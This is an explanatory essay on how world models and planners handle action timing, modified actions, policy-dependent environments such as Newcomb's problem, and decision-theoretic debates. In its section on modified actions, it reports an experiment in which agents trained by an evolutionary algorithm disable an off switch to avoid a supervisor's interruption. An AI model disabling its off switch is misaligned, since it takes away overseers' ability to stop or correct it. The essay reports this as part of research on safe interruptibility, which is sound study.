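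Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and needs 25 metres to stop, a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared. Its camera shows an obstacle 27 metres ahead. A planner that feeds BRAKE into a turn-based model predicts that the car will stop with 2 metres to spare. But if the planner takes a quarter of a second to decide, the car travels 5 metres before the brakes come on, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). The model of how the car brakes may have been accurate, but the planner applied it to a state that was out of date by the time braking began.

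Ramstedt and Pal add the action already in force to the state. The state and the action then advance together:

κ(s′, a′ | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s, a).

During each step, the old action a takes the world from s to s′ while the agent computes a′, which takes effect in the next step. This is provably equivalent to turn-based interaction with an environment whose state includes the pending action. In the example, each step lasts a quarter of a second. The planner gives the model the current command, KEEP SPEED, for the first step and BRAKE from the second step on. It correctly predicts a stopping distance of 30 metres, so the agent has to start deciding at least that far away.

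The larger state can make learning harder. Ramstedt and Pal found that Soft Actor-Critic, a model-free algorithm, did worse on simulated control tasks when the tasks ran in real time. A new action doesn't take effect until the following step, so the algorithm needs two updates instead of one to connect the action with its consequences. An algorithm they designed for real-time use outperformed Soft Actor-Critic in both real-time and turn-based settings.

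Using this method with a learned world model requires a record of when each command reached the brakes. If the log only pairs each image with the command computed from it, the model learns the computer's delay as part of the car's behaviour. It might learn, for example, that the car rolls on for 5 metres after BRAKE, which would no longer be true with a faster computer.

The method also assumes a constant delay. Ramstedt and Pal give the agent exactly one step to choose, so a slower policy has to work in stages and the command from a faster one has to wait. This doesn't suit an agent that can decide how long to think. If the planner doubles its rollouts and takes half a second, the car needs 35 metres to stop. The agent can't use the model to decide whether a better plan is worth the extra 5 metres, because the model has no action that means "think for longer".

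When designers choose the agent's program, they can weigh the benefits of longer computation against the delay. Orseau and Ring describe Stuart Russell's idea of *bounded optimality*, in which each program runs on a given computer for a short time per step, such as a hundredth of a second. If the program has no answer ready, a default action takes effect. The best program is the one that scores highest under these conditions. Thinking too slowly lowers a program's score, even if the program has no model of its own speed.

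### The command and the movement

A command can also change on its way to the motors. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, give several possible causes, including damaged actuators, safety constraints, a human who takes over, and errors from compressing a policy to fit small hardware. They represent all of these with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds one function to the ordinary kind,

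P_A(a | π, s),

the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without any modification, this is just π(a | s).

Suppose a fault reverses half of the corridor robot's commands before they reach the wheels. In square 2, an EAST that arrives intact leads to square 3 with probability 0.9, and one that arrives as WEST does so with probability 0.1. Choosing EAST therefore works half the time. What a world model learns about EAST depends on which command the log records:

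| Command in the training data | Model's prediction for EAST | True rate with the fault | True rate after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one the robot chose | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| The one the wheels received | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The planner needs a model trained on the commands the agent chose if the fault will last, or on the commands the hardware received if someone will repair it. A similar choice arises when a human supervisor corrects a self-driving car during training but won't be there afterwards. A model trained on the car's chosen commands may learn that steering towards a ditch is harmless, because the supervisor always steered away in time. A model trained on the executed commands doesn't learn this, but it has to extrapolate what happens when the car drives into the ditch, because it has no examples of that.

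Langlois and Everitt tested several algorithms that learn without a world model on two small grid games. In one game, a bottle of whisky gives a small reward but makes many of the agent's later moves random. In the other, a supervisor may stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disables its off switch. Agents trained with Q-learning, which estimates the value of the actions that were actually executed, drank the whisky and did not disable the off switch. Agents trained with an evolutionary algorithm, which scores whole policies by their total reward, avoided the whisky and disabled the switch.

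A designer would presumably want an agent that both avoids the whisky and leaves the switch alone. Each algorithm got only one of these right, because it either accounted for changes to its actions in both games or ignored them in both. Langlois and Everitt say that an algorithm can get both right if the designer decides, for each kind of change, which command it observes. If Q-learning observed its chosen commands in the whisky game, the drunkenness would become part of the environment's dynamics, and it would learn to avoid the bottle.

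State augmentation offers a way to keep both kinds of information. One can log both commands, add the condition of the fault to the state, and learn separately how a chosen command c becomes an executed action a and what a then does:

P(s′ | s, c) = Σ_a P(a | s, c) P(s′ | s, a).

An engineer who repairs the fault then has to change only the first factor. The planner's free input is c, which it must choose without access to what the wheels will receive. *Discovering Agents* (2022) draws the process this way, with a decision that can depend on the state but not on the result of the modification. The data must include measurements from the wheels, since the robot's computer has a record only of what it sent.

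This works only if the change depends on nothing beyond the state and the agent's choice in that state. P_A takes the whole policy as an input, so it also covers cases where a supervisor inspects the policy network before letting the agent act. Langlois and Everitt note that such cases can't be rewritten as ordinary state transitions.

### Different worlds behind the same interface

If the log contains only the commands the robot chose, a model trained on it can't distinguish a fault in the robot from a problem with the floor. A fault that reverses half the commands produces exactly the same data as a floor so slippery that every command works half the time. A planner can treat the two cases alike, but a mechanic needs to know which one to fix.

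Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, study this kind of ambiguity in general. They define an *interface* as the set of probabilities

p(y_0, …, y_t | a_0, a_1, …),

where the a's are the agent's actions and the y's are the outcomes that reach it, including rewards. A world model, in their sense, is a process with internal states that generates these probabilities. Many different world models generate the same interface, and no agent can tell them apart from its own inputs and outputs, however intelligent it is. In one of them, the state is simply the entire history of actions and outcomes. Others compress the history heavily.

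Rosas and colleagues want to use such models to test AI agents before release, so they see the freedom to choose among equivalent models as an advantage. A tester can choose the one that needs the least memory, or one that makes the causes of a bad outcome easier to trace, though no single model is best for every purpose. The interface also does not depend on the agent's architecture, computing power or internal workings, so the same simulated world can test very different agents.

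A world model that takes actions as a free input gives a probability for what follows any sequence of actions, even if no working agent is left to choose them. This is a drawback when the agent's own machinery matters. For example, one robot might carry its computer in its chest while another receives its commands by radio. Their records can be identical until something crushes their chests. Afterwards, the radio-controlled robot may still roll east when it receives EAST, while the other never issues another command. The model gives a probability for what follows EAST in both cases.

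An interface also measures time in steps rather than seconds. If the simulator waits for each command, an agent that answers in a millisecond and one that takes an hour get the same results for the same actions. A designer can make the simulated world advance with a real clock, which would show how slow decisions affect the results. But a tester who wants to know what the agent decides when its computer is damaged has to damage that computer or simulate the fault in the agent's program, because changing the simulated world only changes what the agent observes.

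## Environments that respond to the agent's policy

Suppose a company wants to know whether its self-driving cars should drive carefully or aggressively. Each morning a test car picks one of the two styles at random, and the company records its accidents and travel times. Other drivers can't tell which style the car has picked, so they treat it the same way every day. Careful days are a little slower and a lot safer. A world model fitted to the record predicts this, so the company makes every car drive carefully.

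Other drivers then learn that these cars always give way, and they start cutting them off. Journeys take much longer than the model predicted, and some of the safety benefit disappears. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) uses this example and cites reports of people bullying timid self-driving cars on real roads. The company's experiment failed because other drivers respond to how the car usually behaves, and the experiment varied only what the car did on a particular day. Confounding and a lack of data were not the problem, since the car chose its style at random and the company had plenty of data on both styles.

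An environment that responds to the agent's policy is *policy-dependent*. Bell and colleagues write its transition and reward functions as T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π), where π is the agent's policy. An action-conditioned world model leaves out π. The omission does no harm while the policy stays the same, because the training data reflect that policy's effects. But a planner uses the model to find a better policy, and the model's predictions may be wrong once the agent adopts that policy.

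Most environments depend only partly on the agent's policy. A wet road lengthens a car's braking distance whether its driving policy is timid or aggressive, and Bell and colleagues expect most of a car's surroundings to be similarly independent of the policy.

### Newcomb's problem with two kinds of predictor

Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in print in 1969, is an extreme case. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts the million in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves the box empty if it expects two-boxing.

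What a world model learns here depends on what the predictor has access to. Suppose it can read the agent's policy but can't foresee the agent's random draws. If the policy one-boxes with probability p, the predictor fills the box with probability p. At p = 0.9 the box is full nine times in ten, whichever action the agent happens to draw. One-boxing therefore earns $900,000 on average and two-boxing earns $901,000. A model fitted to this record favours two-boxing, so training lowers p, and the next record looks worse:

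| p | Average for one box | Average for two boxes | Average for the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 | $100,900 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more than one-boxing in every row, but lowering p by 0.1 costs the agent $99,900 per round. The agent ends up with $1,000 per round, even though each successive model was accurate about the policy that produced its data.

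Now suppose that 99% of the time the predictor correctly predicts the action the agent actually draws, perhaps because it has a copy of the agent's random-number seed. One-boxing then earns an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000, and two-boxing earns an average of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000, or $11,000. These averages are the same for every p. A model fitted to any record that includes both actions will predict a higher payoff for one-boxing, and it will still be accurate after the agent switches to one-boxing.

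Both models have one row for each action and show how the reward varies with the action drawn, but they lead to opposite choices. With the policy-reading predictor, the draw carries no information about the opaque box once p is fixed, so the rows differ only by the $1,000 in the transparent box. With the action-matching predictor, the draw is strong evidence about the opaque box, and the rows differ by $979,000. Neither model includes the effect of p on the reward, but that effect matters only with the policy-reading predictor.

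Bell and colleagues point out that the action-matching version, the more common one in philosophy, is an ordinary Markov decision process. They consider the policy-reading version more realistic for AI, because a program can randomise its actions and anyone with its source code can work out the probabilities.

With these payoffs, an action-matching predictor only has to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxing to be the better choice. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals* (2020) instead analyses the problem in terms of information and proves that the better choice depends on how much the player expects the predictor's extra data to reduce its uncertainty about the player's decision.

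Old data can also reverse which action looks better. Suppose the predictor reads policies, and half of the recorded rounds come from a policy with p = 0.9 and half from one with p = 0.1. Most one-boxing rounds come from the p = 0.9 policy, so one-boxing averages $820,000 over the whole record. Most two-boxing rounds come from the p = 0.1 policy, so two-boxing averages $181,000. A model that isn't given the policy behind each round therefore predicts a higher payoff for one-boxing. An agent like Dreamer could reach either conclusion, depending on how much old experience it keeps.

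### Is the two-boxing advice a mistake?

Decision theorists disagree about whether the policy-reading version reveals a defect in the model. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would cause. When the agent chooses, the million is already in the box or it isn't, and taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way. On this view, the model correctly ranks taking both boxes higher for a single choice. One-boxers leave richer because the predictor put the million in their box, but they would have left with $1,000 more if they had taken both.

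A causal theorist can still object to what happens during training. Anyone who sets the policy before the predictor reads it affects what goes into the box, and so should set p to 1. In repeated play, if two-boxing today leads the training algorithm to lower p, tomorrow's box is less likely to be full. The fitted model misses this causal effect because it treats each round as separate.

The causal theorist has a stronger objection to the action-matching version. If a technician overrode the robot's choice at the last moment, in a way the predictor didn't foresee, the contents of the box would not change, and taking two boxes would be worth $1,000 more than taking one. In Pearl's terms, the $990,000 and $11,000 come from seeing the action, but the model treats them as the results of setting it.

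*Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for, so it favors one-boxing against the action-matching predictor. Against the policy-reading predictor, the favored act depends on what the agent knows about its own p. If the agent considers all values of p equally likely, drawing "one box" is evidence that p is high. One-boxing then has an expected value of about $667,000 and two-boxing about $334,000. An agent that knows its p is 0.9 learns nothing from its draw, so an evidential theorist would also rate two-boxing $1,000 higher. If the same agent is choosing a policy rather than a single act, it should choose p = 1.

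*Functional decision theory* treats a choice as the output of a procedure that the predictor has run or examined. The agent chooses the output that would be best wherever the procedure's result matters, which means one-boxing against both predictors if they are accurate enough. Supporters would call the two-boxing advice a defect, because the model varies the choice while holding the prediction fixed. In *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, Altair (2023) describes a closely related theory, timeless decision theory, and argues that causal and evidential decision theory both fail systematically on such problems. Critics object that an agent following functional decision theory leaves $1,000 behind after the contents of both boxes are settled. The theory also needs an account of when two physical processes count as running the same procedure.

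The three theories disagree mostly about a single choice made after the box is sealed. They all agree that a designer choosing a policy in advance should choose one-boxing. The fitted model predicts the next draw correctly, but it is the wrong guide for choosing which policy to install because it has no input for p.

When a person or program assigns the reward, that overseer's decision theory can also affect the agent's behaviour. Oesterheld (2019) considers overseers who reward an agent according to the expected utility they calculate for its action, and works out when the agent's behaviour reflects the overseer's theory and when it reflects the agent's own.

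### Which policies can learning settle on?

Bell and colleagues prove general results about model-free agents that learn a value for each action in each state and increasingly choose the action with the highest value. In a one-step game like Newcomb's problem, the values these agents learn are the same two averages that a fitted world model would contain, so the same problem arises.

The results use the concept of a *ratifiable* policy, from philosophical decision theory. A policy is ratifiable if every action it might take has the highest expected reward, given that the agent is following that policy. Against the policy-reading predictor, p = 0.9 is not ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would get $1,000 more by drawing "two boxes". One-boxing every time isn't ratifiable for the same reason. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time.

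Bell and colleagues show that if a learning agent settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every state the agent keeps visiting. The proof requires that the agent choose the highest-valued action with a probability that approaches 1, and that its values become accurate whenever its policy settles. Q-learning and similar methods that store values in a table meet the second condition if they keep trying every action, use suitable learning rates, and face an environment that changes continuously with the policy. No such agent can settle on one-boxing against the policy-reading predictor, even though one-boxing earns a thousand times as much as two-boxing.

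An agent that stops exploring has a weaker condition to meet. The actions it still takes must be equally good, but it may be wrong about how good the others are. Always taking the same action meets this condition, so an agent could keep one-boxing because it no longer tries two-boxing.

Every continuous environment of this kind has at least one ratifiable policy, but an agent may never reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, the agent must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and Death goes to the city he predicts the agent will choose. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that almost always picks its favourite action, and occasionally a random one, can't do this, so it never settles on a policy.

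A softmax agent, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities, can mix actions more gradually. Bell and colleagues tested softmax agents in a version of Death in Damascus that gives an agent half the reward for survival if it meets Death in Aleppo. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two thirds of the time, and the agents reliably found it if their randomness decreased slowly enough. Bell and colleagues also constructed a game in which a softmax agent almost surely never settles on a policy. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with heavy penalties for losing, agents kept switching between actions in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that this goes on forever.

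A ratifiable policy can also be a poor one. Suppose the agent plays against a copy that follows the same policy. Each earns 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Always choosing B earns half as much as always choosing A, but it is ratifiable because switching to A while the copy still chose B would earn nothing. Sometimes the ratifiable policy is the right one. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows the agent's policy, it is to play each move with probability one third, and some value-based agents learn to do this.

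### A navigation app that changes the traffic

A policy can affect its environment even if nobody reads or predicts the policy. Machine-learning researchers call a prediction *performative* when using it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a navigation app sends a share p of its drivers along a back road. The journey takes 10 + 20p minutes on the back road and always takes 25 minutes on the main road.

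While the app sends 10% of drivers to the back road, that road takes 12 minutes. A model fitted to these journeys predicts 12 minutes for the back road and 25 for the main road, so the app sends everyone to the back road. The back road then takes 30 minutes. After retraining, the model predicts 30 minutes for the back road, and the app sends everyone to the main road. If the app instead shifts drivers gradually towards the faster road, it settles with 75% of them on the back road (p = 0.75), where both roads take 25 minutes. Retraining now changes nothing, and the drivers are no better off than if they had all used the main road.

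The best share is 37.5%, which reduces the average journey to about 22 minutes. This share isn't ratifiable, since each main-road driver could save 7.5 minutes by switching. Research on performative prediction makes the same distinction between a *stable* model, which retraining doesn't change, and an *optimal* one, which performs best after people have reacted to it. A similar problem arises in recommendation systems. Bell and colleagues mention viewers who would like to watch a cat video but don't because they know more cat videos will follow. The success of a recommendation then depends on the system's usual behaviour as well as on the video.

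The operator of the navigation app could find the best share by trying several values of p, recording p with each journey, and fitting travel time as a function of both the road and p. Bell and colleagues point to a general form of this approach, in which a network learns to predict expected reward from the policy itself. This avoids the failures described above in principle, but it may be much harder to do for a neural network policy, which may have millions of parameters, than for the app's policy, which is a single number.

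### Environments that run a copy of the agent

A policy-dependent environment may respond to what the agent would do in situations that never come up. In *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues (2021) study *extended environments*, which receive the agent's program as well as the history of actions and observations. The environment can then run a copy of the agent on any history, real or invented, and base the reward on the copy's output.

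In one of their games, Tempting Button, the agent sees a button on 25% of turns. It earns 1 for pushing the button and loses 1 for not pushing it. On the other turns there is no button, and its action makes no difference. The environment instead asks a copy what it would do if there were a button. The agent loses 1 if the copy would push it and earns 1 if the copy would not. For an agent that pushes buttons with probability q, the average reward per turn is

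0.25(2q − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2q) = 0.5 − q.

The agent therefore does best by never pushing a button, even though pushing one always earns 1. A world model trained on this game would correctly learn that pushing a visible button earns 1 and that the agent's actions in an empty room don't matter. A planner using the model would push every button and average −0.5.

Alexander and colleagues ran four standard model-free agents in the game for 100,000 steps. Q-learning averaged −0.449 per turn, DQN −0.467, A2C −0.498 and PPO −0.242. An agent that pushed at random would have averaged 0, better than all four.

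An environment's dependence on the agent's policy can be invisible in a log of actions and observations. Alexander and colleagues describe two agents that always choose action A and so behave identically in every situation they can reach. They differ only in what they would do next if they had just chosen B, which neither ever does. An environment that queries a copy of each agent about this case can reward one agent and not the other. The logs would then contain different rewards after identical histories, and a world model trained on both could only treat the difference as chance.

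They also propose a simple change to the agent, called a *reality check*. Before acting, the agent checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If not, it ignores everything after its first action and repeats that action. In an ordinary environment the check never fails, so the agent's behaviour stays the same. But when an environment runs a copy of the agent on a history containing actions the agent would not have taken, the copy now always gives the same action, which makes the environment's rewards easier to learn.

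Alexander and colleagues tested this by adding a penalty to the pole-balancing game Cart Pole for acting differently from how the agent would have acted if all its past rewards had been zero. In ten runs of 10,000 episodes each, the reality check significantly improved both DQN and PPO. It did so by simplifying the agent's hypothetical behaviour, without teaching the agent anything about it.

### What an action parameter can hide

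Demski and Garrabrant's universe program, which runs the agent twice, already showed that a designer has to decide where the action enters a model. Vladimir Nesov's essay *Controlling Constant Programs* shows why this can be hard to get right. In one of its versions of Newcomb's problem, the world is a function of the agent's action:

world(action) = [1,000,000 if agent2() = 1, otherwise 0] + [1,000 if action = 2, otherwise 0].

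Here 1 means one-boxing, 2 means two-boxing, and agent2() is the program that the predictor uses. agent2() always returns the same answer as the agent's own program, agent(), but the two may share no code. A planner that tries both actions while leaving agent2() unchanged will find two-boxing better by 1,000. Nesov argues that writing the action as a parameter makes one dependence on the agent explicit and distracts from another that matters just as much. A designer can't find the hidden dependence by searching the world's code for copies of the agent, because agent2() doesn't have to look like one.

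Nesov replaces the parameter "action" with agent(), so the program takes no input and its code alone determines its output. The agent tries to prove a statement about what would follow from each possible decision, such as "if agent() = 1 then the world returns 1,000,000, and if agent() = 2 then it returns 1,000", and then makes the decision with the best outcome. The agent can be said to control the program even though the output is already determined, because it doesn't know the output in advance and its own decision helps to determine it. Since the agent works out from the code how the output depends on its decision, the method works even if the code contains a predictor that nobody has labelled as one.

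An agent that reasons like this is exposed to the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. Nesov describes a partial protection in the comments on the essay. If the agent proves that it won't take some action, it takes that action immediately, so it can never prove that an option is impossible as long as its reasoning is sound. This kind of reasoning also requires the world's source code and enough time to find the proofs, and one reader asks how it would deal with worlds too complicated for that. A learned world model has only a log to learn from, where agent2() would appear at best as an unexplained tendency for the box to be full when the agent takes one box.

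### The Nirvana trick

Another method, from *infra-Bayesianism*, keeps the action as an input but represents the predictor differently. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who writes as Diffractor developed the theory for agents that cannot include a complete description of the world among their hypotheses. An ordinary Bayesian agent has one probability distribution, but an infra-Bayesian agent can have a set of them and no view on which is correct. It chooses the policy with the best worst case. If one slot machine pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent plays the second, which guarantees at least 0.4.

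*Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* defines an ordinary environment as one that responds to the history and the latest action but has no input for the policy. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* represents dependence on the policy by using one ordinary environment for each policy that a predictor might expect, with the prediction written into it. If the agent contradicts the prediction, it receives a special observation called Nirvana, which ends the history and counts as infinite reward.

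For Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, there are two such environments:

| | Predictor expects one box | Predictor expects two boxes | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent takes two boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

A wrong prediction gives infinite reward, so it can never be the worst case. That leaves only the cases where the prediction matches the policy, so the agent takes one box. Without the infinite rewards, a wrong prediction would pay $0 for one-boxing and $1,001,000 for two-boxing. The worst cases would then be $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, so the agent would take both boxes. Each column is an environment with a free action input, and the dependence on the policy comes entirely from the infinite rewards and the worst-case rule.

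*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* also considers a milder Nirvana, which gives the maximum reward on every later step. This is mathematically tidier but doesn't always work. If the predictor's mistake concerns a situation that is very unlikely or far in the future, a finite bonus may be too small to outweigh the harm a wrong prediction does to the agent, and the worst case can then include a wrong prediction.

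The construction assumes deterministic policies, so it doesn't directly describe an agent that one-boxes with probability 0.9. It also requires a separate environment for each policy, and the number of policies grows quickly. An agent that chooses between two commands in each of 20 situations has over a million possible policies.

Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this kind. Some readers suspect that its solution only restates the answer. One commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism Distillation*, an introduction to the theory, writes that the agent seems equivalent to an evidential decision theorist who is certain that the predictor is never wrong. The person who replied agrees about Newcomb's problem but describes a case where the two agents differ. A predictor tosses a coin and, if it lands tails, asks the agent for $100. If it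 lands heads, the predictor pays a large prize, but only if it expects that the agent would have paid on tails. After tails, an evidential agent refuses because paying only loses money, while the infra-Bayesian agent pays because it judges its policy across both outcomes.

The objection seems right for Newcomb's problem. The designer already knows that the prediction will match the policy, and uses the infinite rewards to encode this. The rewards allow the problem to be expressed with ordinary environments, but they don't help an agent discover that it is facing a predictor.

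### An infra-Bayesian agent in practice

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built what they describe as the first working agent of this type. It handles only problems with a single state and a finite number of outcomes. Their Newcomb test has $1 in the transparent box and either $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the policy but may be inaccurate. With accuracy α, it expects one-boxing with probability

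p(2α − 1) + (1 − α),

which equals p for a perfect predictor and one half for a predictor that guesses. Raising p by a small amount Δ raises the expected contents of the opaque box by 10(2α − 1)Δ dollars and gives up Δ dollars from the transparent one, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. Over 1,000 episodes at each level of accuracy, the agent consistently chose the better policy. The same approach also found the best policies in the coordination game and in both versions of Death in Damascus, which require random choices.

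This agent doesn't need the Nirvana trick, because its program evaluates a list of candidate policies, taking each one as an explicit input. Its success in the Newcomb test doesn't depend on worst-case reasoning either, since an agent that calculated the ordinary expected value of the same policies would make the same choices.

Worst-case reasoning made a difference in another of their experiments, which had no predictor. The agent chose between two slot machines, and in "risky" worlds the one that paid out more often could also cause a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, an ordinary Bayesian agent that initially put the figure at 1% suffered this loss in 65% of runs, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct starting belief did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse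 because of its caution. Its median shortfall from the best possible policy was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

In the Newcomb test, Aryal and colleagues gave their agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. An agent that had to discover the predictor from experience would need to try different values of p and record which one it used in each round. The self-driving car company would have to do the same with whole cities, giving each one either consistently careful or consistently aggressive cars and waiting for other drivers to notice.

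## The agent's own later choices

Even on an empty road, whether a car should start a difficult turn depends on how well it will steer halfway through. A world model predicts what any steering command would do at that point, but not which command the car will choose. So a planner that compares multi-step plans has to assume something about who or what will choose the later actions.

### Three ways to fill in the later actions

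The simplest assumption is that every action in the plan is free, as in "EAST four times", which is called *open-loop* planning. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) illustrates a drawback of this with a short route that has two passages, one of them blocked. Suppose the agent can see which passage is open only after it enters. Getting through is worth 10, getting stuck is worth 0, and a long, safe route is worth 6. "Enter, then left" and "enter, then right" each work half the time, so each is worth 5 on average, and the best open-loop plan is the safe route. A *closed-loop* plan can include "enter, then take whichever passage is open", which is worth 10. *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning* (2026) defines the value of information as the closed-loop value minus the open-loop value, which is 4 here. To save computation, its planner uses closed-loop planning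 only where this difference exceeds a chosen threshold.

Many robots plan open-loop but replan constantly, a method called *model-predictive control*. In *Model-Predictive Control via Cross-Entropy and Gradient-Based Optimization* (2020), for example, the planner searches for a good sequence of actions, carries out the first, discards the rest and searches again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the method doesn't require a learned policy. It can therefore run without predicting what the agent will do later.

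Replanning can greatly increase an agent's success rate. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026), planning only once instead of replanning cut success from 89.6% to 61.8% in PointMaze, a maze task, and from 36.1% to 12.5% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into place. A wider search can sometimes make up for not replanning. When planning once was given the same total amount of search as replanning on Push-T, it succeeded in 70 of 144 episodes, compared with 52 for replanning.

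But replanning doesn't correct the value of the first step. At the start of the short route, the planner still values entering at 5, so the robot takes the safe route. If someone placed the robot inside the short route, it would look, replan and take the open passage. The planner undervalues entering because it assumes the robot will stick to a fixed sequence of actions, though the robot will replan once inside.

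In MuZero's search, the later choices depend on what the search has found so far. As it continues, more and more simulations follow the better continuations of a move, so the move's average value shifts towards the value of choosing well from then on. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that this type of search converges on the optimal policy for a single agent, and on best play by both sides in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss. MuZero judges which play is best using its learned model.

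This is a reasonable assumption for MuZero because it runs a new search before every real move, although the search sometimes adds little to the policy prior. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that in Atari games, MuZero performed well even when it chose moves by the prior alone, and its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move. In Go, it continued to benefit from searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training.

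MuZero would still have trouble with the two passages. Its dynamics function returns a single next state for each action, and Schrittwieser and colleagues left chance events for future work. Its value estimate just after "enter" can be 10, because the estimate was trained on real episodes in which the agent saw which passage was open. One step deeper in the search, "left" and "right" are worth 5 each, so a longer search lowers the value of entering towards 5.

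Dreamer draws the later actions from its current actor, which receives each imagined state as input and can therefore respond to which passage is open. Hafner and colleagues write that its critic likewise predicts returns "under the current actor behavior". The predicted returns are thus those the agent would get if it kept acting as it does now, whether well or badly. In Dreamer 4, the policy also learns to predict recorded actions up to eight steps ahead.

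MuZero and Dreamer both predict the agent's behaviour, but they do so separately from the dynamics model. A less skilled actor would therefore lower the value of a plan that relied on skilful later actions, but it would not change the predicted result of any single action.

### Professor Procrastinate

A well-known case in moral philosophy shows how much these assumptions can matter. Jackson and Pargetter (1986), in *Oughts, options, and actualism*, describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time. If he accepts, though, he will keep putting the work off, and the review will come very late or never. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), Holly Goldman devised the original version in 1978, with a graduate student's paper in place of the book.

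Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and not writing it is worth −10, and declining is worth 0. The professor writes 20% of the reviews he accepts.

| How the planner fills in the second action | Value of accepting | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free: "accept, then write" | 10 | Accept |
| Chosen well, by the model's estimates | close to 10 | Accept |
| Drawn from the current policy | 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6 | Decline |

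The same world model produced every row, and it correctly predicts the outcomes of both writing and not writing. The advice differs between rows only because of who supplies the second action. With these payoffs, accepting is better if the professor is more than 50% likely to write.

The middle row describes a search like MuZero's. Even if the prior for writing is only 0.2, about 44 of the first 50 simulations that pass through "accept" go on to "write", giving an average value of 7.6. After 800 simulations the average is about 9.3. MuZero would be right to accept, because it would search again later and choose to write. The professor's later choice, however, comes from a different process than the one that made the plan. A machine can have the same problem if, for example, a careful planner decides when a car should enter a roundabout and a cruder controller then drives it through.

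The −6 in the last row also changes if the policy is still learning. Dreamer starts its imagined rollouts from recorded situations. If some of these come just after an acceptance, the actor can train on rollouts from there and learn that writing brings more reward. Once its probability of writing rises above 0.5, accepting has a positive value.

### Possibilism and actualism

Philosophers usually assume that the professor could write the review but would not, and ask whether he ought to accept. *Possibilists* say he ought to, because an agent ought to perform an act if it is part of the best series of acts the agent can perform over its life. *Actualists* disagree because they compare what would actually happen after each act, and declining would turn out better than accepting.

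The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst outcome. If the professor accepts because he ought to, the review doesn't get written. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which the student gets no job offers and dies by suicide, and possibilism still implies that the professor should accept. Possibilists reply that he has an unconditional obligation to accept and write, and perhaps also a conditional one to decline, given that he won't write.

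Critics of actualism object that it lets people off too easily. The professor escapes a duty to help merely because he is disposed to behave badly. In a more extreme case, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, though he could kill nobody. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. Actualists reply that it is worse to ignore what people will actually do.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who try to keep part of the possibilist answer. They hold that the professor ought to decline, and also that he ought to accept and write. He can't do both, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), they argue that he can still do everything he ought. If he did accept and write, accepting would no longer lead to no review, so he would have no duty to decline. A drawback of their view is that he ought to "accept and write" even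 though it is false that he ought to accept. A planner that has to output either "accept" or "decline" would need another rule to choose between these obligations.

Another of Goldman's examples shows how predicting one's own actions can go wrong. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. It would be best to stay in his lane and not accelerate, but he is about to change lanes without accelerating, which will disrupt traffic more than changing lanes and accelerating would. He should accelerate if we hold the lane change fixed, and stay in his lane if we hold his speed fixed. If he follows both pieces of advice, he accelerates in his lane and hits the truck.

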